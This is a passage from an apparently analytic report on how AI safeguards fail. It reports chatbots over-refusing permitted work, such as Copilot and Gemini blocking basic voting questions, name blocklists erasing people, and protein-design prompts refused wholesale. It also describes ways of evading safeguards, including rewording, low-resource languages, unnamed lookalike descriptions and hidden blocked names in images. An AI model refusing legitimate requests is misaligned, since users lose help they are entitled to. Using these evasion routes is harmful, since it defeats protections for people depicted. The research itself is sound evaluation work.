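No new wording consistently produced the most unsafe answers. Averaged over the five models, the share of unsafe answers was 12.4% for the original wording and between 7.9% and 12.5% for the others. In 20 comparisons between an original and a new wording, the only statistically significant increase was in GPT-4o-mini's unsafe answers, which rose from 7.6% to 13.5% in Chinese.

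But the wording that led to an unsafe answer varied from request to request. The table shows how often a model gave an unsafe answer to the original wording, and how often it did so for at least one of the five versions. The last column shows the share of a separate set of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in the original wording but refused in another.

| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, at least one wording | Harmless, newly refused |
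|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a model can look stable on average and still be inconsistent. If its unsafe answers for the five wordings had always involved the same requests, the share that failed at least once would have been 14.9%, its rate for the worst single wording. If failures in one wording had been unrelated to failures in another, the share would have been

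1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅),

where p₁ to p₅ are its failure rates for the five wordings. This comes to about 42%. The actual figure, 27.8%, lies between the two, so the content of the request mattered but the wording did too.

Random variation doesn't seem to explain the result. Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two of the models five times each, at the setting that makes answers most repeatable. The wording of the answers often changed, but no request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

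Some rewordings also lost the request's original harmful intent. According to the judge, only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept it, compared with 92–94% of the other versions. The failure rate for indirect questions may therefore be low partly because some of them had become harmless. Excluding the versions that had lost their intent hardly changed the overall finding.

The effect on harmless requests was about as large as the effect on harmful ones, though the two sets covered different topics. This looks more like general uncertainty about where the boundary lies than a gap in the safeguards that clever wording exploits. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studies the same uncertainty by paraphrasing harmless requests and looking for cases where a model accepts one version but refuses another with nearly the same meaning.

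A benchmark that uses one wording per request will miss many failures. Zhou and colleagues tested five versions of each request. Testing a single version found on average 53% of the requests that a model failed in at least one version, and testing three found 85%. The percentages apply only to these five versions, and three of the four new ones came from the same translation software. A wider range of wordings would probably reveal more failures.

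### Requests in other languages

Government AI institutes from several countries tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Results tended to be slightly worse in the other languages than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English results.

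Protection was strongest for intellectual property in most languages and weakest against attempts to override the model's instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of those attempts. For privacy, several languages did better than English, the best by about 8 percentage points on one model and 14 on the other.

A translated request may not test the same thing as the original. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested a copyright violation, because the copyright had expired in Canada. Each language's results also came from a single run, so small differences between languages may not be meaningful.

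The gap can be wider in languages with little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared 23 languages and found that models refused fewer harmful requests in such languages but still answered harmless ones, so they had not simply stopped understanding instructions.

The study also trained detectors to recognise harmful requests from the models' internal activations. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the detectors scored above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the activations often contained the information needed to identify a harmful request, but the models did not refuse it.

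The harm scores were smaller in the languages with less training text, which suggests one way this could happen. Suppose harmful requests in English score about 5, harmless ones score about 1, and the model refuses above 3. If scores in another language are half as large, harmful requests score 2.5 and harmless ones 0.5. A detector can still separate the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses neither. Lowering the threshold for that language would fix this invented example, but a real model has no single threshold that engineers can reset.

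Earlier research found that a refusal direction taken from one language also worked in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that only one of the 14 languages in that research, Yoruba, had very little data by standard criteria. It extends the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and warns that users of the least-resourced languages may get systematically weaker protection.

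The gap is hard to measure because the software that detects refusals may also work less well in these languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested models on prompts in ten African languages and on English translations of the same prompts. A standard evaluator detected few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions, and more in English. The researchers counted more refusals in the African languages when they used an evaluator they had developed. They think this is partly because their evaluator could process longer texts without cutting them off, so the standard one may have missed some refusals.

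## Lookalikes produced without the name

A user can leave Zoë Marsh's name out of a request and still get her face. Lookalike evasion is deliberately obtaining a recognisable likeness of a person, character or brand without naming it. Likenesses also appear by accident, when the model responds to an ordinary description with a famous face or design that the user didn't have in mind. A name blocklist catches neither case, because the request contains no listed name. Checking the finished image may work better, but only if the check can identify who or what the image resembles.

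### How a description leads to a known face

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions. If thousands of captions mention a character's name alongside the character's job, clothes and colours, the model links all these words to one design. A prompt containing only the other words can then produce that design, especially if few other training pictures fit the description.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompts that leave out a character's name can still produce the character, using 50 popular characters from films, animation and video games. With the image model Playground v2.5, prompts containing the name produced about 60% of the characters, and 60-word descriptions without the name produced about 48%. Sometimes two generic words were enough. The most effective words were usually ones that often appeared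 with the character's name in the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images. Words chosen from text-only collections generally worked less well, which suggests that models learn to link words with characters from captions.

A model also needs enough training pictures of a subject to imitate it. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* They used existing models because training new ones on different numbers of pictures would have cost too much. For sets of 400 people or artistic styles, they counted the training pictures of each, generated 1,000 images of each, and measured how closely the generated images resembled the training pictures. They then looked for the picture count at which the resemblance jumped, which was 200 to 600 for three early versions of Stable Diffusion. The estimate assumes that all faces are about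 equally easy to learn and that every picture helps equally.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs of 1,269 people on Wikipedia with the faces that four image models generated from their names. The likeness tended to be closer for people whose pages had more views, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. When a model had not learned to associate a name with a particular person, it generated a face that fit the name.

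Alper and colleagues also developed a test that needs no photograph of the person. It generates four images from a name and measures how much the faces differ, since a model that has learned someone's face tends to produce the same one each time. It also checks whether the average face resembles the faces generated for other names. These measures separated real names from slightly altered ones with an AUC of 0.86 on one model and 0.77–0.79 on the other three. For the least-viewed tenth of the people, the AUC was 0.41–0.56, about the same as guessing, so the models treated most of those names like invented ones.

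Removing a character's pictures from the training data may not be enough to keep the character out of a model's output. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) cite evidence that generative models can reproduce copyrighted content they never explicitly trained on. They argue that developers should set measurable limits on what a model produces, instead of trying to make it resemble a model that never saw the data.

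### Fourteen models, with and without names

The broadest test of lookalikes so far is Sony AI's July 2026 benchmark, by Hoag and colleagues. It covers 201 subjects in five categories: celebrities, superheroes and villains, other comic and cartoon characters, video game characters, and commercial logos. The subjects come from both Western and East or Southeast Asian countries, and some are much better known than others.

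There are 1,809 prompts, nine for each subject. Three of the nine include the name, and two of those add a description. The other six leave the name out and use short descriptions, longer descriptions or lists of keywords. A language model wrote the descriptions, and software rejected any that contained the name or a known alias. Many prompts included clues such as the subject's occupation, franchise or series, which may have made refusals more likely.

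The researchers ran all the prompts through fourteen image models in March 2026 and calculated two rates. If N is the number of prompts and M the number of images produced, the rates are:

Generation refusal rate = (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N) / N

IP occurrence rate = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_M) / N

B is 1 if the system refuses a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. D is 1 if a detector finds a recognisable character, celebrity or logo in an image. "IP" stands for intellectual property, which here includes celebrities' likenesses.

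Both rates include refused prompts in the denominator. Suppose a system refuses 40 of 100 prompts, and 30 of the remaining 60 produce a recognisable image. Its occurrence rate is 30%, although half its images are recognisable. A system can therefore lower its occurrence rate by refusing more, without changing the images it makes.

| Model | Prompts refused | Recognisable result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
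| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Three commercial Stability AI models | 1% each | 38–42% |
| Three models run from downloaded weights | 0% each | 34–44% |

DALL·E 3 produced few recognisable results even though it refused only 11% of prompts. OpenAI rewrites names and brands into generic terms, which would have this effect, but the benchmark cannot confirm that this was the cause.

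Across all fourteen models, about 50% of prompts with the name gave a recognisable result, compared with 27–28% of prompts without it. The models refused only 7–8% of the prompts without the name. Leaving the name out therefore made a refusal less likely but also made the subject harder for the model to draw.

The three strictest models, from Amazon and Runway, had similar occurrence rates with and without names, but the kind of content that got through changed. These models refused about 80% of prompts with names, including almost every prompt that named a character or celebrity. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. But when a prompt described a superhero or villain in up to 60 words without the name, Runway's model produced a recognisable result 43% of the time.

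The next table gives averages for all fourteen models on those longer descriptions.

| Subject described without its name | Prompts refused | Recognisable result |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Commercial logos | 2% | 31% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Other comic and cartoon characters | 9% | 27% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

A superhero's costume is much easier to describe than a celebrity's face. Hoag and colleagues note that some of the celebrity descriptions were fairly generic. Developers may also have removed celebrities from their training data or altered the faces in finished images. The 8% figure therefore doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle a better description.

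The strictest models refused only 1–2% of prompts about logos, with or without the name, compared with roughly 30–70% in the other categories. DALL·E 3 was the exception among commercial models, refusing 24% of logo prompts, more than in any other category. Some developers may have decided to allow logos because they appear in many harmless pictures of streets or shops.

Hoag and colleagues found that the average refusal rate was only 1.2 times as high for better-known subjects as for "less mainstream" ones, while the occurrence rate was 1.7 times as high. They had expected safeguards to favour famous subjects, as a list of priority names would. But a small language model had generated the subjects' names, so even the "less mainstream" subjects were famous enough to appear in its output.

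### How far to trust the detector

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, decided which images were recognisable. Hoag and colleagues chose it from fourteen candidates after testing them on 14,809 images that people had labelled. It had the best F1 score, 71.3%. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, which is the share of flagged images that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

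The detector was right on 67.7% of the images. Combined with the F1 score and the number of images in each class, this implies a recall of about 86%, a precision of about 61% and a false-positive rate of about 48%. The detector flagged only 8% of the celebrity results in the main benchmark, so its false-positive rate there must have been much lower, at least for celebrities.

The test images were probably harder, because many of the negative examples were failed attempts to draw the subject and may have looked quite similar to it. The labels also recorded whether an image showed one particular subject, while the detector looked for any character, celebrity or logo. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct detections of a different character, celebrity or logo.

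These problems make small differences between models unreliable. The detector also recognises famous subjects more easily than obscure ones, so the benchmark may exaggerate the effect of fame on occurrence rates.

### Earlier tests and remedies

He and colleagues had already looked for ways to prevent these likenesses without changing the model. They used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts in the style of DALL·E's own rewriting, and they also tried negative prompts, which tell the model what to avoid. At each step of generation, the model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once for the prompt (ε₊) and once for the negative prompt (ε₋). It then combines the two:

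ε = ε₋ + g(ε₊ − ε₋),

where a guidance strength g above 1 pushes the picture away from the negative prompt.

The table shows how many of the 50 characters still appeared, averaged over three runs. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, judged the images with 82.5% accuracy.

| Negative prompt | User's prompt gives the name | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
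| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Telling the image model to avoid copyrighted characters in general didn't help, but naming the character to avoid cut the number of lookalikes left after prompt rewriting by almost half. The image model may represent the concept of copyright poorly, so this result doesn't rule out a better learned judge. But the remedy that worked required the character's name, even when the user hadn't given it. For their main tests, He and colleagues assumed that another part of the system could supply the name, and they separately demonstrated two ways of finding it.

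Rewriting sometimes failed because the new prompt described the character too well. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more words closely associated with it than those that didn't. The full combination also worked on three other image models, reducing the number of characters from 25–34 to 2–5. It was less effective on VideoFusion, a video model, where 11 of 28 remained.

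Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, added another step: generating several pictures and keeping the most ordinary one. They define the originality of a picture c, relative to a prompt x, as its average distance from the other pictures that the prompt could produce:

Originality(c | x) = E[d(c, y)],

where y is a picture generated from x and d measures how different two pictures are. In practice, the system compares each picture with the others it has just made and returns the one with the lowest average distance.

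Suppose pictures A, B and C show ordinary plumbers and D resembles a famous one. The distance is 0.2 between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.7 between D and each of the others. A has the lowest average distance from the other pictures, 0.37, so the system returns A. But if three of the four pictures had resembled the famous plumber, the system would probably have returned one of those. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, and their full method first rewrites the prompt in 20 ways to make that outcome less likely.

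They tested the method on the 50 characters from He and colleagues with three image models. When the prompt gave the name, the unprotected models drew between 28 and 41 characters. Rewriting with negative prompts reduced this to between 1.3 and 6.7, and genericization reduced it to between 0.3 and 3.3. When the prompt gave only a description, the unprotected models drew 13 or 14 characters. Rewriting with negative prompts left about one, and genericization left none on two models and one on the third.

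The system has to make 20 pictures and throw 19 away, and the one it keeps may differ from the user's request in its details. Chiba-Okabe and Su assumed that the system would receive the correct character name for the negative prompt. Their results therefore don't show how well the method would protect a character that the system failed to identify.

In 2023, OpenAI measured how often DALL·E 3 produced likenesses of real people. When given 500 prompts written by GPT-4 that asked for public figures, an early version showed a public figure in 2.5% of its images, and the version with full safeguards showed none. For 500 less explicit prompts from early users, the rate was 0.7%. These tests can't establish that implied requests succeeded more often than explicit ones, because 0.7% is only three or four prompts and a result of zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

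### Why identity needs a reference

OpenAI's testers could count public figures only because GPT-4 and the human reviewers could recognise them. Any output check on identity likewise has to compare a face with some record of what particular people look like. A learned model can detect a realistic face without such a record, because realistic faces share common features, but the picture alone doesn't show whether the face belongs to Zoë Marsh, to the schoolteacher or to nobody.

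Characters and brands raise the same problem. *CopyJudge* (2025), a system for judging whether generated images infringe copyright, compares them with the copyrighted works because similarity is a relation between two pictures. Learned models can also judge from memory, but they have difficulty with near misses. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures of five famous characters and on pictures that shared only some of those characters' features. According to Hoag and colleagues, recall was generally above 80% but precision was below 60%, so many of the pictures the models flagged were only near misses.

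For people, an explicit check could work like Stable Diffusion's image filter, with stored face embeddings instead of concepts. This blocklist of faces would be much harder to evade by rewording than a list of names, because it checks the image rather than the prompt. If a misspelling, translation or description produced the same recognisable face, the image would still be blocked. But the check would miss the schoolteacher, as the list of names did, if nobody had added her face.

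A vision-language model needs no separate reference list, but it can name only subjects it learned about in training. The detector in the Sony benchmark worked without being given the subjects to look for, and it gave the right name for 89.6% of its correct detections that showed a single subject. Such a model's references are stored in its weights, where engineers cannot easily read them or add a person who has just opted out.

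Checking a face against a longer list produces more false matches, as it does with names. If a stranger's face has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given entry, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match is about 1% for a list of 10,000 people and 63% for a list of a million. Engineers could raise the similarity threshold to reduce false matches, but the check would then miss more drawings, unusual angles and imperfect likenesses of people on the list.

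Alkhatib and colleagues favour thresholds with a statistical guarantee, and their main example is split conformal prediction. To apply it to the senator, engineers could collect 99 generated images that people agree show her, score each one for similarity to her stored face, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The check would then miss at most 5% of new images of her on average, provided they came from the same source as the 99. Users who look for prompts that defeat the check would break that condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover false matches or people who are not on the list.

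A rule against all realistic fake arrest photos avoids these difficulties because it applies no matter whose face is shown. Policies that depend on identity, such as those on consent, opt-outs and brands, still require working out who or what is shown.

### Doubles, private people and artists' styles

A woman who looks almost exactly like the senator might ask for a portrait of herself. A face check would refuse it, and no threshold could reliably separate two faces that similar. If the service allowed the portrait because the woman had consented, someone could use her likeness to make what is in effect a fake photo of the senator. The service has to decide whether it is protecting a person or an appearance. Whether an image deceives people may depend more on the scene and the caption than on whose face it shows.

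The risk to the schoolteacher depends on what the user supplies. Alper and colleagues' results suggest that an image model will usually invent a face for an obscure name, so her name alone is unlikely to produce her likeness. The picture could still harm her if someone published it with her name underneath. A recognisable likeness would normally require a photograph of her, which the user might upload.

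When a user uploads a photograph of the schoolteacher, the service can compare the result with her face even if she is on no list. It can also apply stricter rules to every upload that shows a real person. But the photograph doesn't show whether the schoolteacher agreed to its use. A private person who wanted protection in advance would have to give the service a photograph, and Alper and colleagues point out that some people will be unwilling to do that.

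An artist's style is harder to define than a face, which normally belongs to only one person. The models that Verma and colleagues tested could imitate some styles from a few hundred pictures. The researchers measured the imitation by comparing the models' output with the artists' own work. A commercial check could make the same comparison, but it would also match students, collaborators and other artists who paint in a similar way.

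OpenAI's safeguard for DALL·E 3 dealt mostly with names. It blocked requests for the style of a living artist, and ChatGPT's instructions, which users extracted, were to replace some artists' names with what was effectively a description of their style. Replacing the name may make the imitation less exact, but it doesn't stop the model from drawing something similar.

The boundary also depends on facts that aren't visible in a picture, such as whether the artist is alive. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, OpenAI restricted living artists' styles after GPT-4o users made many images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. The article says OpenAI later applied these restrictions to its video generator Sora 2, but also that its demonstration of Sora 2 included the Ghibli style. A rule about living artists doesn't clearly cover a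 studio's style.

### Video, voices and music

A video can reproduce a person's face, movements and voice together. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it tried to block videos of all real people except users who had consented through a feature called cameo, which recorded their likeness. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that check the prompt, video frames and audio transcripts, and a reasoning model that reviews the finished video.

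Cameo gave OpenAI references for people who wanted to appear, but OpenAI most needed to block likenesses of people who hadn't enrolled. It had to recognise them by other means, which sometimes failed. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards for voices and likenesses and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. had also complained, although the consent policy MacRumors describes covered living people.

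The system card's published results cover kinds of harmful content and don't measure how often Sora 2 produced an unauthorised likeness. On adversarial prompts for nudity and sexual content, the safeguards caught 98.4% of the violating videos that used someone's likeness and 96% of those that didn't. They wrongly blocked 2.4% and 3.8% of the permitted videos, respectively. In its own tests, OpenAI could therefore detect sexual content well whether or not the video used someone's likeness, but the results don't show how well it recognised people in harmless scenes.

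After OpenAI began blocking copyrighted material in Sora 2, 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* found that indirect requests could still produce recognisable characters and a near-likeness of a real streamer whose name the model refused. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that the tighter rules also led to refusals for characters in the public domain. A check has to look up a character's copyright status, just as it has to look up whether an artist has died.

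ByteDance has also tightened the safeguards on its Seedance video model, after an earlier version angered American film studios. According to PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, a study found that Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood characters and actors' likenesses.

By March 2026, OpenAI let Sora users upload photographs of other people if they stated that they had those people's consent. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that videos made from these photographs faced stricter rules than videos made with the consent feature, by then renamed "characters". It also counts a person's voice as part of their likeness. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026.

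The speech check that OpenAI describes in most detail would not detect a cloned voice. It scans a transcript for policy violations, so it could catch a threat or a fraudulent message, but the transcript would be the same whether or not the voice resembled the senator's. To recognise her voice, a system would have to compare the audio with a recording of her, as a face check does with a photograph. OpenAI may have had such a check, but the system card gives no results for voices.

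Sora also blocked attempts to make music that imitated living artists or existing works, again without published failure rates. Imitations of an existing song are easier to detect because software can compare a new recording with the original. An artist's style of singing or composing has no single original, and other musicians may share it. OpenAI accepted takedown requests from creators, but they had to notice the imitation themselves and identify the work it resembled.

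## Harmless requests that get refused

Blocklists and learned refusals both stop people from doing things the policy allows. Blocklists tend to affect anyone who needs to mention a listed name or word, while learned refusals tend to affect people whose work sounds dangerous, such as crime novelists and biologists.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and instead showed an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors. By the time Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) appeared, OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer", but users had found five other names that still stopped the app.

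Some of these people had complained about ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reports that ChatGPT identified Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery case, although his lawyers say he was the one who reported the bribes. Guido Scorza had written about using European data protection law to make OpenAI delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

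| Name | Who it refers to | Known history |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 over the false bribery claim |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim about him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection regulator | Publicised his deletion request |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Had never complained |
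| David Faber | US television journalist | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear, since many people have this name | OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake |

The block was an output filter in the ChatGPT app. Answers usually stopped just before the name or partway through it, and the app could also delete text it had already displayed. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) could still get all six names from the models, because their requests did not pass through the app's filter.

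Zittrain asked OpenAI for an explanation and wrote about it for *The Atlantic*, in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). OpenAI told him the list contained a "tiny number" of names, which it had added because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the people named. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that had hardly changed since, and OpenAI said it planned to build something more refined.

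Only some of the people on the list had complained, although journalists had guessed that all of them had. OpenAI added Zittrain's name because of what it found when it checked what ChatGPT said about a few professors, including him. Ars Technica also tested the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT wrote it.

The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim about Hood by name, but it also kept the chatbot from saying that he had reported the bribery or that he was a mayor. He had complained about one false statement, but the filter could not target individual statements. Turley said that the program had "effectively erased" people like him after they pointed out an error.

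The filter also could not distinguish between people with the same name. If 500 people are called David Mayer and one of them asks for privacy, blocking the name protects him but makes ChatGPT less useful to the other 499 and to anyone who writes about them. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student with that name.

Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint from The New York Times, describes David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester whose name a Chechen rebel had used as an alias. A terrorism watch list included the alias, and the historian had trouble travelling, moving money and receiving academic correspondence until he died in 2023. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's block on the name was connected to him. Users also suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of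 the banking family, but he said he had made no request, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024).

The block could also affect users who had not asked about anyone. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image containing a barely visible blocked name could halt a chat, leaving the user with no idea why. Ars Technica points out that website owners could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a blocked name in it.

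OpenAI's first statement said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. The company then admitted a mistake with the name David Mayer, which worked again by 3 December. The other five names still caused errors the next day (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*). The practice seems to have continued. In his 2025 column *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, the cartoonist Ted Rall wrote that ChatGPT could not produce his name. He had published an article in 2023 accusing ChatGPT of libelling him, and he said OpenAI had not answered his emails.

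### Pages removed for a single word

A blocklist can also exclude people long before anyone makes a request. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a huge collection of English web pages used to train language models such as T5. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, which originally served to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

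Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so it hit long pages hardest. This is a predictable result of removing a whole page for one word. If each word has a chance q of being on the list, independently of the others, a page of n words has a chance

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

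of containing at least one. With q at 1 in 10,000, the filter removes 4% of 400-word pages and 13% of 1,400-word pages, even if the longer pages are no ruder.

The researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages into groups by topic. The largely sexual groups contained only 31% of the pages, while others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they examined, those for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. They read a small sample by hand and found that 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. These included discussions of same-sex marriage.

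The list also removed some dialects much more than others:

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so it probably mislabelled some web pages, but the gap is very large. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to clean web text. A word list removes harmless pages and misses hateful writing that uses none of the listed words. They also expect models trained on the remaining text to work less well for the people whose writing is missing. These users would see poor answers rather than refusals, and would have little reason to suspect a word list.

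### Questions about elections

In 2024, Google and Microsoft made their chatbots refuse questions on the whole subject of elections. The research group AI Forensics had found factual errors in about 30% of Copilot's answers to election questions. Together with the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur, it had also found that chatbots would suggest disinformation as a campaign tactic. In response, both companies added a filter that replaced answers about elections with a standard message.

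That July, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot for *(S)elected Moderation*, using 100 questions that ordinary citizens might ask. Half were about the European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. They asked each question twice in each of ten languages, 2,000 queries in total. The table shows how often Copilot refused in five of the languages.

| Language | European election | US election |
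|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Greek | 23% | 20% |

Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* describes a May 2024 test in which Google's Gemini did not answer questions about how to register to vote from abroad, how to vote by post and when the results would come out. In a smaller test, Gemini refused 98 of 100 questions, while ChatGPT, which had no comparable filter, answered most of them.

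Romano and colleagues count refusals as successes, because they think a chatbot that gets election facts wrong should not answer. From the voter's side, most of these refusals look like false positives, since asking how to vote is harmless. When the researchers asked whether voting in European elections was compulsory, ChatGPT said no member state required it, although five do. A refusal would have been better than that answer, but a correct answer or a link to an official source would have been better still.

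Small changes in wording also affected what the filter blocked. The researchers varied only the term for Europe in ten questions about the European election. Across five languages, Copilot refused 81% of the versions with "European parliamentary" and 62% of those with "Euro". Either a list of terms or a classifier that had learned to rely on them could explain this. Like ChatGPT's filter on names, this one was part of the consumer product. Google's models answered through the API, even when the researchers used earlier prompts for campaign material, all of which Gemini's web version had refused.

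Three months later, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, repeated part of the test and discovered by chance that Copilot's refusal rate in English had fallen from 90% to 30%. The four languages they retested were now all at roughly 30%, because Microsoft had made them more equal by having Copilot answer more questions in English.

Filters on political subjects also affect questions about named politicians. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared refusals across several chatbots and languages. Gemini's web version refused more often than most because of its safety filters, and it often returned an error instead of an explanation. It refused most often when asked about politicians from the United States and other developed countries.

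### Safe questions with alarming words

Researchers look for similar mistakes in trained refusals by writing harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The first such benchmark, XSTest, had 250 handwritten prompts. Its successor, OR-Bench, used language models to produce 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones.

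Cheng and colleagues did the same for images with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. They had one language model write and screen the prompts. People then checked samples from each category and found that at least 92% of the prompts the model had passed as harmless were harmless. The researchers then kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse, so the benchmark's refusal rates are well above those in everyday use.

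Inside ChatGPT, DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, compared with only 7.5% through the API. The image model was the same, so most of the difference probably came from the chat model and other safeguards around it. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had only an external image checker, refused none of these prompts.

Across models and categories, safety on harmful prompts and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean they always rose together. Part of this correlation comes from how Cheng and colleagues measured safety. They counted a response as safe if the model refused or produced a harmless image, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The correlation describes the five systems they tested and doesn't show that every improvement in safety must bring a similar rise in over-refusal.

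Current models still disagree widely about what to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about designing proteins. The prompts came in groups of three that set the same task for different targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), one from a dangerous germ (borderline), and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls (dual-use). The researchers sent each prompt five times, and three other models judged the answers.

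The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same prompts. To reach 94.6%, the strictest model must have refused at least about 84% of the benign prompts, even if it refused every borderline and dual-use one.

An overall refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether a model is refusing the right things. Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, which here is

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts.

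A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. The strictest model could score at most about 0.16. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so its extra caution brought little benefit on this test.

Weidener and colleagues see two results as signs that a separate safeguard in Anthropic's API, rather than the models themselves, was responsible for the refusals. Almost all of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) carried the same safety-policy code. Changing the models' general instructions had little effect on how often they refused, whereas it changed the refusal rates of other companies' models by 27 to 87 percentage points. A biologist would be refused either way, but Anthropic would need to know the source to fix the problem.

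J counts every dual-use refusal as correct, which is too generous because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. The researchers assigned risk levels using database labels and official lists of dangerous organisms. Within each group of three, the task stayed the same while the target changed, so the benchmark partly tests whether a model has learned to refuse in response to a name.

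### What an extra layer of refusals costs

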